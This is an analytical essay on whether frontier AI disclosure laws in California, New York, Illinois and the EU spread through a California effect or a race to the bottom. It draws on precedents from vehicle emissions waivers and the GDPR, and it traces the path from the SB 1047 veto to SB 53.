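# California Effect or Race to the Bottom: Which Way Frontier AI Disclosure Rules Spread

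## What the California effect and the race to the bottom predict

The California effect and the race to the bottom are rival accounts of how regulation changes when governments with different rules share the same firms and customers. In the California effect, a large market with strict rules leads companies or other governments to adopt its standard beyond its borders. In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules, or decline to make any, for fear of losing industry to places with looser ones. Scholars developed both ideas by studying company law, pollution and consumer products. Since 2025 the same question has arisen for "frontier" AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few companies train with very large amounts of computing power.

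California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois approved a third law, SB 315, in 2026. All three require developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes comparable duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet them. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override state laws. The list of new laws alone doesn't show whether other governments are copying a strict leader or the leaders are giving way.

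### How a race to the bottom works

The best-known version of the race to the bottom comes from American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and the law of the state it chooses governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In a 1974 article, the law professor William Cary argued that states competed for incorporations by writing laws that favored managers, who choose where to incorporate, over shareholders. He described a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead". According to *Delaware as Demon*, a later article in Colorado's law review, he expected Delaware to change its own statute to match if another state offered managers a more attractive law. Delaware has a lot of revenue to protect. *The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson 2020) puts the yield of its franchise taxes, company fees and corporate income taxes at $1.21 billion in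 2016, or 31% of its net budgetary revenue.

Environmental lawyers similarly argued that states offer lax pollution standards to firms that can move, and gain jobs and tax revenue in return. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, summarises this argument in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*.

Even when legislators are sensible and honest, each state can end up worse off, as a two-state game with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose an industry brings 10 points of jobs and tax revenue in total. If both states have the same rule, each hosts half the industry and gets 5 points. If their rules differ, every firm moves to the state with the weaker rule. A strict rule also spares its state's residents harm worth 4 points.

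| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A 9, B 9 | A 4, B 10 |
| **State A is lax** | A 10, B 4 | A 5, B 5 |

Both states start with strict rules and 9 points each. If A weakens its rule, it attracts the whole industry and scores 10, while B drops to 4. B can then raise its score to 5 by weakening its rule too. Both states now have weak rules and 5 points each, down from 9. Neither can return to 9 alone, because the first to restore its strict rule falls to 4.

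The result depends on how many firms would move. Suppose only a share *m* of the firms in the strict state leave when its neighbour undercuts it. A state that weakens its rule then gains 5*m* points of industry and loses 4 points of protection, so it comes out ahead only if *m* is greater than 0.8. If half the firms would move, a state gets 7.5 points from undercutting a strict neighbour and 9 from staying strict, so no race begins. A race also doesn't begin if protection is worth 6 points instead of 4, because a state then does better to stay strict even if every firm leaves.

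Revesz criticized the race argument in 1992 along roughly these lines. He argued that states in effect sell firms the right to locate within their borders, and that if competition among sellers of widgets is desirable, someone has to explain why competition among states is not. He thought it leads to an efficient allocation of industry. In a chapter also titled *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, he called the race argument "analytically flawed, at least as a general argument for federal minimum standards". Four legal scholars (Kirsten Engel, Daniel Esty, Joshua Sarnoff and Peter Swire) published objections, and Revesz answered them in a further article. Much of this dispute is about whether the real numbers resemble the ones in the table. The game shows that a race can happen, which is consistent with Revesz's qualifier "at least as a general argument".

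Revesz did accept a different argument for federal rules. When pollution crosses a state line, the state that hosts the polluter gets the jobs while its neighbour bears part of the harm, so the host regulates too little even if stricter rules would not drive any firm away. The harms that AI laws address would cross borders just as easily, because the victims of a misused model may live far from the company that trained it. A state might therefore adopt weak AI rules even without a race to the bottom, so a weak rule by itself is poor evidence of one.

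The words "top" and "bottom" are also ambiguous. Swire thought "race to laxity" was a better name for what most writers mean by a race to the bottom, and Magnuson points out that scholars of the race to the top disagree about whether the top is the strictest rule or the best one. In the cases from 2024 to 2026, "up" and "down" refer only to strictness, and a strict rule can still be a bad one.

### When firms must sell in both states

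The outcome changes if each state's rule applies to whatever firms sell there, wherever the firms are located. Moving no longer helps a firm, so each state keeps its 5 points of industry whichever rule it chooses. A strict state scores 9 and a lax state 5, so neither gains by undercutting the other. If firms also find it cheaper to make a single product for both states, residents of the lax state get the 4 points of protection without a law of their own.

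This assumes that firms would rather comply than give up the strict state's customers. California is big enough to make that a fair assumption in many industries, and the political scientist David Vogel named the effect after it in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. Car emissions are the usual example. According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of ten essays that grew out of Vogel's book, virtually all scholars who have examined the popular belief in a race to the bottom challenge it. The essays' findings are mixed, with some standards growing stricter and national differences persisting.

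Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Her main addition was to say when it should happen. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), lists five conditions that a jurisdiction's rule has to meet before markets will spread it.

The first condition is market size relative to a firm's other markets. European rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, but they changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did. The second is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish firms that break them. Without that capacity, even a large economy's rules don't spread. The third is that the jurisdiction must want strict rules. Only the strictest rule spreads, because a firm that meets it usually meets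 the others as well. Bradford notes that the United States had the strictest consumer and environmental rules until the 1980s.

Her fourth condition, which she calls inelasticity, is that the target of the rule cannot easily leave. Consumers in Europe stay there, so a firm either meets the rule or loses them. Capital can move more easily, since a company can list its shares or register its ships elsewhere. Scholars still debate whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the strict American corporate governance law of 2002, raised standards abroad or drove foreign companies off American stock exchanges.

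The first four conditions only let a jurisdiction regulate the foreign firms that sell to it. The fifth, non-divisibility, spreads the rule beyond that jurisdiction, because the firm cannot keep different standards in different places or gains nothing by doing so. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford distinguished several reasons for this. Some are legal, as when companies cannot complete a global merger country by country. Others are technical, as when a service handles everyone's data in one system. Often separate versions are possible but cost too much, and some firms keep one standard because they do not want customers elsewhere to feel less well protected.

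The inelasticity condition is hard to apply to AI laws because an AI developer is both an inelastic and an elastic target. Its customers in California or New York will stay there, but it can move its headquarters, staff and data centres, at some expense. A law that covers any company offering a model in the state depends on where the customers are, so the second version of the game applies. If a law covered only companies that train models within the state, the first version would apply, and states would be tempted to undercut each other.

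### Two ways to spread, and two ways to override

A rule can spread de facto, when firms follow a strict jurisdiction's rule in places that don't require it, or de jure, when another government passes a similar law. Bradford thinks de facto diffusion tends to make de jure diffusion more likely, because exporting firms that have paid to meet the strict standard have reason to lobby their own governments to impose it on competitors who sell only at home. She adds that de jure diffusion often never follows. This may be because, as in the game, a state gains little by passing a law if its residents already get the protection without one.

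Governments also copy each other for reasons unrelated to firms. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung list four channels for de jure diffusion. A government may adopt a blueprint because it expects it to work, international bodies may promote it, earlier de facto diffusion may have made it easier to adopt, or trade terms may reward adoption. In a passage on Europe's law for online platforms, they suggest that disclosure rules could spread de facto so long as firms do not have to reveal something especially damaging to themselves. If Google had to publish its search model in full, for example, website owners could exploit it to climb the rankings, and Google might then keep separate algorithms for Europe and everywhere else.

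In the United States, Congress can end the contest between states through preemption, because a valid federal law prevails over state law. Under floor preemption, the federal law overrides weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones standing. Under ceiling preemption, it bars states from setting stricter rules than its own. A floor at the strict level leaves only the cell of the table where both states score 9. This result is the traditional argument for federal minimum standards in environmental law. A ceiling at the lax level holds both states at 5. The effect of a ceiling on protection therefore depends on how high Congress sets it.

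Congress can influence states without passing anything. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that Delaware's main competitive pressure came from Washington, and very little from other states, because the federal government takes over the big issues or threatens to. If he is right about company law, a state that softens its AI rule may be responding to pressure from Congress rather than competition from Texas.

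### The duties at stake

Frontier AI laws regulate what developers write down, publish and report, and mostly don't restrict what they may build. American state laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model above a computing threshold, usually 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which in California and New York means those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The European Union's threshold for the equivalent duties is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models.

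Five duties recur in the debates. In a frontier AI framework, a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what point it adds safeguards, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A transparency report accompanies each new model and covers its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. A developer files an incident report to tell the authorities about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model. In an audit, an outside body checks the developer's work, so the public does not depend on the company's own account. Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who report dangers or violations to the government.

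*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. According to the comparison, the American laws cover only extreme harms, such as an event that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. All nine call for a published framework, sometimes redacted or summarised, along with risk assessment and mitigation. They differ more on the other duties.

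| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | As in California | Mandatory | Mandatory, with two exceptions |
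| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Absent from the final text | Yes | Mainly through a separate EU directive |

The two European exceptions apply when a model is similar to one already considered safe or when the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The outside check is the most contested item in the table. According to CSIS, earlier versions of the California and New York bills included it, but both legislatures removed it.

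### Convergence on a moderate template

Both races assume that a state wants to stand out by being looser or stricter than its neighbours. Magnuson thinks states often want to blend in, and he calls the result a race to the middle. He gives four causes. A state that copies an established rule can see how it has worked elsewhere. Companies like rules they already know. A rule is more useful when it matches the rules of other states. And Congress is less likely to step in when a state's rule is mainstream, which extends Roe's point about Delaware to all states. Magnuson finds the middle reassuring in some ways because it limits both kinds of excess, but he warns that a widely adopted mediocre rule can crowd out a better one.

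Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, offers a version of this for AI, in which regulators facing a technology nobody fully understands watch each other's efforts and copy selectively, and no single jurisdiction sets the rule. CSIS reaches a similar view from the content of the frontier laws and calls the process "coevolution". The most demanding state proposals failed, and those that became law were modest and close to what companies already did. CSIS doubts that Brussels was the source. The American computing threshold goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, and many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in each negotiation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, backed California's failed first bill (SB 1047) and then chaired a working group on the European code.

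Market size could have mattered even if the states shared advisers. New York's legislators could have talked to the same experts as California's and still copied California because every large developer was already complying there. The moderate template is also the hardest of the three outcomes to recognise, because the California effect would produce near-identical state laws too.

### Four tests

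Four questions distinguish the outcomes reasonably well if they are applied to the duties a law imposes, rather than to its title or its sponsors' speeches.

1. Do later laws copy, exceed or undercut the first? Undercutting suggests a race to the bottom, while copying a strict rule or going beyond it suggests the California effect. Convergence on a template looks like copying in which the unusual duties drop out along the way, whichever state proposed them. What the first law was like matters here, since a faithful copy of a rule that its own legislature had already weakened is weak support for the California effect.

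2. Do firms apply the strict rule elsewhere? The comparison has to be with what they did before the rule existed. Sixteen AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, before any American state had a law on frontier AI, and others joined later. Those commitments already called for a published safety framework. A framework that a company posts for the whole world may owe nothing to Sacramento. New behaviour after a law takes effect is better evidence, especially on duties that companies had not volunteered for.

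3. Do firms leave, or withhold products? Lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when a company arranges its business so that a weaker rule applies. Moving a headquarters and declining to release a model in a strict jurisdiction are separate acts: the first escapes a rule that follows the developer, and the second gives up customers to escape a rule that follows the product. Threats of either cost nothing to make. Bradford observes that the feared flight of businesses to "pollution havens" did not happen in large numbers, so only actual departures and withheld releases should count for much.

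4. Does the strict jurisdiction weaken its own rule and cite competitors? This weakening from within, or dilution, is the most direct sign of a race, and it can happen before a law passes as well as after. The stated reason needs checking against the timing and against who asked for the change. A governor who cites rival states is describing the first version of the game. One who cites a coming federal law is closer to Roe's Delaware, and one who only says that the bill was badly drafted may be right.

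## The precedents: vehicle emissions and data protection

People who expect strict AI laws to spread usually have two precedents in mind, California's limits on car exhaust and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both rules reached beyond the jurisdictions that wrote them, though neither spread through market size alone.

### How California's car standards spread

California began statewide control of vehicle pollution in 1957, eight years before Congress passed any law on car emissions. Other states then became more active, and Congress worried that carmakers would face a patchwork of rules. In 1967 it barred every state except California from setting emission standards for new vehicles. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in her September 2026 decision in *California v. United States Environmental Protection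 Agency*.

To use its exemption, California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones, and then ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The EPA can refuse if that determination is arbitrary, if California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards conflict with the Clean Air Act's general provision on vehicle emissions. It has granted more than 100 waivers and, by California's account, has refused one in full only once.

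For the first ten years no other state could use California's standards. In 1977 Congress allowed the others to adopt them if their rules were "identical" to California's and carmakers had two years' notice. Other states can therefore choose between the federal standard and California's, but they can't write a third. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimates that the states following them account for 39.7% of new light-vehicle registrations and 25.4% of new heavy-vehicle registrations.

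Those percentages help determine whether it is cheaper for a carmaker to build one version or two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a carmaker sells 1 million cars a year, a car that meets the strict standard costs $100 more to build, and keeping two versions in production costs $70 million a year. If strict states buy 10% of its cars, building the other 900,000 to the strict standard costs an extra $90 million, so two versions are cheaper. If strict states buy 40%, the extra cost falls to $60 million and a single strict version is cheaper. In general, a single strict version is cheaper when *c* × (1 − *s*) × *N* is less than *F*, where *c* is the extra cost per car, *s* the strict states' share of sales, *N* the number of cars and *F* the cost of keeping two versions.

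The 1977 clause requires other states' standards to be "identical" to California's, which raises *s* because every state that leaves the federal standard adds its buyers to California's. If the 17 states had each written a different strict rule, no single rule would have covered 40% of the market, and a car built to meet one state's rule might have failed to meet another's.

Carmakers have behaved roughly as the example predicts. According to Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable*, many of them have been willing to build all their vehicles to California's standards, even where federal rules are looser. The first federal emission standards were also based largely on California's. In 1988 California required carmakers to install on-board diagnostic devices, which monitor a car's emission controls, and Congress required them nationwide two years later.

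This is the California effect in both its forms, de facto and de jure, but Congress had planned for some of it. In the 1967 debate, Senator George Murphy of California said the state would act as a "testing agent" for the country. Federal regulators who later took up California's ideas were using the scheme as Congress intended.

### When Washington withdrew its permission

In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew parts of California's 2013 waiver, including the part that allowed its greenhouse gas limits for cars. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen still made agreements with California to keep reducing emissions. They had already spent money updating their fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. Until the EPA restored the waiver in 2022, California's standard therefore kept some of its influence over large carmakers without full legal force.

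The next attempt went further and used the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. The agency can't issue a similar rule again unless a new law authorises it. In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three of California's waivers and labelled them rules, although it had always treated waivers as individual decisions to which the act doesn't apply. One waiver covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, and the others covered sales of zero-emission trucks and limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles.

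The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, concluded that the waivers were not rules, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. The Senate bypassed both opinions by adopting a new point of order. It passed the three resolutions by slim majorities, and President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

This time large carmakers were on the other side. Toyota, General Motors and others had lobbied for relief from the state rules, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*. Firms had already paid to meet the standards at issue in 2019, but the 2035 rule would have required them to sell a product that, Grist reports, too few Americans were buying. Firms will voluntarily keep to a strict rule when they can sell what it makes them build, and the 2025 lobbying suggests that they rarely will otherwise.

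California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. They argue that the EPA had no authority to relabel the waivers and that Congress breached the separation of powers (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). At a February 2026 hearing on the government's motion to dismiss, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that California's argument was legally untested, but also that there was "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). In July an appeals court let three trade groups for carmakers and dealers join the case, which was still pending as of November 4, 2026.

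Meanwhile the EPA used the same method against older waivers. It sent Congress four more in June 2026, one of them dating from 2009, and another two in July. The fuel industry's trade associations supported the EPA in court, telling the judge that California's waivers reduce their members' sales, a loss that refiners can't avoid by redesigning a car. On September 2 Howell found that the EPA had probably acted unlawfully and granted California a preliminary injunction. She ordered the agency to restore the four waivers to their former status, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*. In October California asked her to void the EPA's action altogether (Chiem, 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*).

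The administration has appealed. On November 4 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. Shepardson reports that the Senate has run out of time for a fast-track vote on these waivers. California is still enforcing its older standards, and carmakers that fall below them risk penalties, according to Grist. A separate federal lawsuit challenges the state's power to limit greenhouse gases from cars at all, on the theory that such limits regulate fuel economy, which states may not do. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that point.

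California's influence over cars rested on two decisions by Congress. It let California go beyond the federal standard, and it let other states copy California's standard but not write their own. State AI laws have no equivalent arrangement. California did not need a waiver to pass SB 53, so there is no permission for the EPA or anyone else to withdraw. Congress would have to override the law with a new statute, and most statutes need 60 Senate votes. But New York and Illinois don't have to match California's text, and each can write its own standard. Carmakers found it cheaper to build one strict car than two versions because other states adopted California's standard. AI developers will have a similar shared standard only if other states choose to copy California's.

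### Where the GDPR reaches, and where it stops

The GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, before it processes personal data, and it gives people rights to see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Maximum fines under the older national laws had ranged from €12,000 to €600,000.

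Much of the GDPR's reach abroad comes from direct legal obligation. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, sort websites by the location of their owners and audiences. The law covers every site owned in the EU, whoever visits it, and foreign sites that serve people in the EU, but not foreign sites that serve users elsewhere. If sites in that last group changed their behaviour, it would be de facto diffusion, whereas changes at other sites may simply be compliance with the law.

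Some companies extended GDPR rights to people the law did not cover. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would offer the GDPR's core rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Several of the world's largest technology firms comply with at least parts of the GDPR everywhere they do business, according to Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025).

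Facebook took a different course. Until 2018 its users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish company, so the GDPR would have covered them wherever they lived. Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion of these users, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to terms with its American parent. Facebook said that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere. Even if that was true, those users would be unable to invoke the GDPR if Facebook later weakened the protections. This was regulatory arbitrage without leaving any market, since Facebook changed only which of its companies served these users.

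Its parent, now called Meta, later complied with the GDPR by building versions of Facebook and Instagram that offer a paid subscription as the alternative to targeted advertising. It has not introduced these versions outside Europe either. Competition Policy International offers an explanation that fits both kinds of behaviour. A firm that gives Europeans better service or more choice risks its reputation if it denies the same to everyone else. But if compliance annoys users or drives away business, the firm has good reason to keep the European version in Europe.

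### Measuring the spillover

Announcements by large companies provide little evidence about ordinary websites. Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 of these websites from May 2017 to November 2018, at 21 points before the GDPR took effect and 12 after. They counted the outside domains, such as advertising networks, analytics services and social media buttons, that each home page contacted when it loaded. Each contact can pass on information about the visitor. They also separately counted the domains that placed a cookie, a small file that lets the domain recognise the same device later.

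The model compares each site with itself. It fits one trend line before May 25, 2018 and another after, and measures the jump between the lines at that date.

| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those placing cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, non-EU audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU site, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
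| Non-EU site, non-EU audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites outside the law, about 62% of the sample, did cut back, but the effect was small and didn't last. They contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% cut is about a third of one domain. By mid-November 2018 they were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their cookie use was back at its old level by October, then fell again on sites of every kind around the time Apple's and Mozilla's browsers began blocking tracking cookies. Sites the law covered kept their cookie use down.

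Even the small drop may not measure voluntary adoption. Peukert and colleagues had no valid control group, since the GDPR could have affected any website, so they rely on the timing of the change and on ruling out other events such as Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. They also note that firms outside the EU didn't know how far the law applied to them. Some of the 2.2% may come from owners guarding against a fine they thought possible, which is closer to compliance than to a Brussels effect.

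Less popular sites made most of the changes. Google, the largest supplier of these outside services, lost about 2.6% of the websites it served, but its market share rose by about 0.27 percentage points from a base of 29.7% because its competitors lost more. The shift is small, but its direction is what one would expect if a privacy rule burdens the largest firm less than its competitors.

### American states chose a different model

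Governments copied the GDPR more readily than website operators did. Graham Greenleaf, a privacy law scholar, calls its adoption by legislatures outside the EU one of the most significant forms of the Brussels effect. In *EU AI Act*, he distinguishes this from the voluntary corporate adoption that Bradford had in mind.

American states borrowed selectively from European law. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets residents see and delete the data companies hold on them and stop its sale. A ballot measure in 2020 added a right to correct data and created a dedicated enforcement agency. These rights resemble European ones, but the GDPR requires a company to justify processing data before it starts, while California mostly lets it go ahead until a person objects.

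By the end of 2025 about twenty states had general privacy laws, and most had followed Virginia's 2021 act more closely than California's. Virginia took the GDPR's vocabulary of "controllers" and "processors" and required companies to assess risky processing and to get consent for sensitive data. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals can't sue, and a company has 30 days to fix a violation before any penalty. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill. Other states then weakened or strengthened the model. Utah left out the risk assessments, while Colorado and Connecticut made companies honour browser signals that opt a user out of tracking, and Maryland limited collection to what a service reasonably needs.

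The spread of state privacy laws was not a race to the bottom, since states that had no privacy law now have one, but it was not much of a California effect either. California passed the first law and one of the strictest, while most of the other states that passed laws built on a weaker text that industry had helped to write. The 1977 clause prevented this for cars by requiring any state that wanted to go beyond the federal standard to adopt California's version whole. Neither privacy nor AI has such a clause, so a company that dislikes the first state's AI law can offer the second state a different draft.

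### Cars, data and documents compared

Bradford's five conditions, which a rule must meet before markets will spread it, look different for each of the three.

| Condition | Car emissions | Data processing | Published safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | About 40% of new American car registrations, with the states that copied California | Europe supplies 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's | Large, since California, New York and the EU all require them |
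| Regulatory capacity | Long experience, but dependent on federal waivers | Heavy fines, with uncertain scope in the early years | New and mostly untested |
| Strict rules | Yes | Yes | Strict about disclosure, mostly silent on what a developer may build |
| Inelasticity | Car buyers stay in the state | Users stay, but a firm can change which of its companies serves them | Customers stay, but a developer can delay or withhold a model |
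| Non-divisibility | Two versions are possible, and one is often cheaper | Partial, since firms can tailor terms and settings by region | Strong for the text, weaker for the duties behind it |

Competition Policy International argues that inelasticity makes digital services easier to regulate than goods. A manufacturer that finds Europe too strict can ship its goods to another country. An online service can add a user at almost no cost, so a firm that leaves Europe loses revenue and frees up nothing to sell elsewhere. The argument is weaker for AI models, because answering each request takes expensive computing power. A developer without enough computing power to meet demand could leave a market and sell the capacity it used there to other customers.

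Non-divisibility works differently for documents than for cars. In the car example, a firm kept one version because two cost more. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a similar cost for AI products whose compliance depends on a basic feature, since the developer has to split the product early and maintain two technology stacks. A disclosure law imposes no such cost, because the model stays the same and a second version of a document takes little work to write. But the developer has no reason to write a shorter version for Texas, since anyone there can read the full account it published for California. A visibly thinner safety document could also invite suspicion. Siegmann and Anderljung see a modest chance that firms will keep Europe's labels on AI-generated content in other countries for a similar reason, because removing them could seem dishonest.

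This makes the text spread almost automatically, so its spread is weak evidence that the rule has spread. Duties that a developer performs privately are easier to confine to one place. New York's authorities won't see an incident report sent to California's unless someone passes it on. Enforcement stays local too, as it did for the users whom Facebook moved out of its Irish terms. A resident of a state without a law can read the framework that a developer published for California, but that state's attorney general can't use SB 53 to penalise the developer for breaking its promises.

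## California: from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53 and the 2026 laws

California hosts most of the leading AI developers, so it has more to lose than any other state if they leave. In 2024 its legislature passed a strict bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025 and two laws on AI auditors in 2026. SB 53 may be narrower because the state was competing to keep the industry, or because it replaced a flawed design with a better one.

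### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, and the legislature softened it before the final votes. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, amendments removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate 30 to 9.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with costly modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

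Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for much beyond training and testing.

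The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to shut down those customers' work.

SB 1047 therefore went well beyond disclosure. A developer could describe its precautions accurately and still break the law if they fell short of reasonable care, and a court could compare them with its competitors' precautions. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

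### Warnings that companies would leave

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". The company also endorsed a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might incorporate outside California or not release models there. Nancy Pelosi and other members of the state's congressional delegation encouraged Newsom to veto the bill.

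OpenAI did not say that it would leave California. It used most of its letter to argue for federal regulation, on the grounds that the federal government has the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down.

Moving wouldn't have helped a developer much. SB 1047 defined a developer by what it trained, regardless of where it had its offices, so a company that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would probably still have had to comply. To avoid the law, it would have had to withhold its models from Californians, as Lofgren suggested. The warning about engineers is harder to dismiss, since founders who expect strict rules may start their companies elsewhere, but OpenAI offered no evidence that they would.

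### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how it determined which models to regulate. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

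Newsom opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation, but he didn't mention companies leaving or any rival state. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public.

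If the veto message gives Newsom's real reasons, the next law should have taken account of how companies use AI models and covered some smaller ones.

### What the expert report recommended

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to design an alternative. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had prominently opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group took comments from more than 60 experts and published its 53-page *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Its members warned that AI could cause irreversible harm and that the chance to set effective rules might not last.

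Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* summarizes the recommendations. Companies would disclose how they obtain training data, what safety practices they follow, how their models performed in tests before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. Developers would have to report serious incidents, in a system like those for aviation and health care, and users could report them voluntarily. Thresholds would depend on computing power and other factors, including a model's capabilities and number of users.

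The group also wanted outsiders to assess the risks, though accounts differ on how firmly. Mondaq describes a safe harbor, which would stop companies from banning independent researchers who test their models. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, describes the report as making a case for mandatory evaluations. Neither describes anything like SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The group favored aligning California's standards with those of other jurisdictions to reduce the burden on developers.

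### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener wrote this bill too, and the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon rewrote its own bill to match.

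The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), counts computing power used for later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. It also counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold for a "large" developer.

A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, including the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change and the reason for it within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule.

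Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic facts in their transparency reports, such as the release date and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

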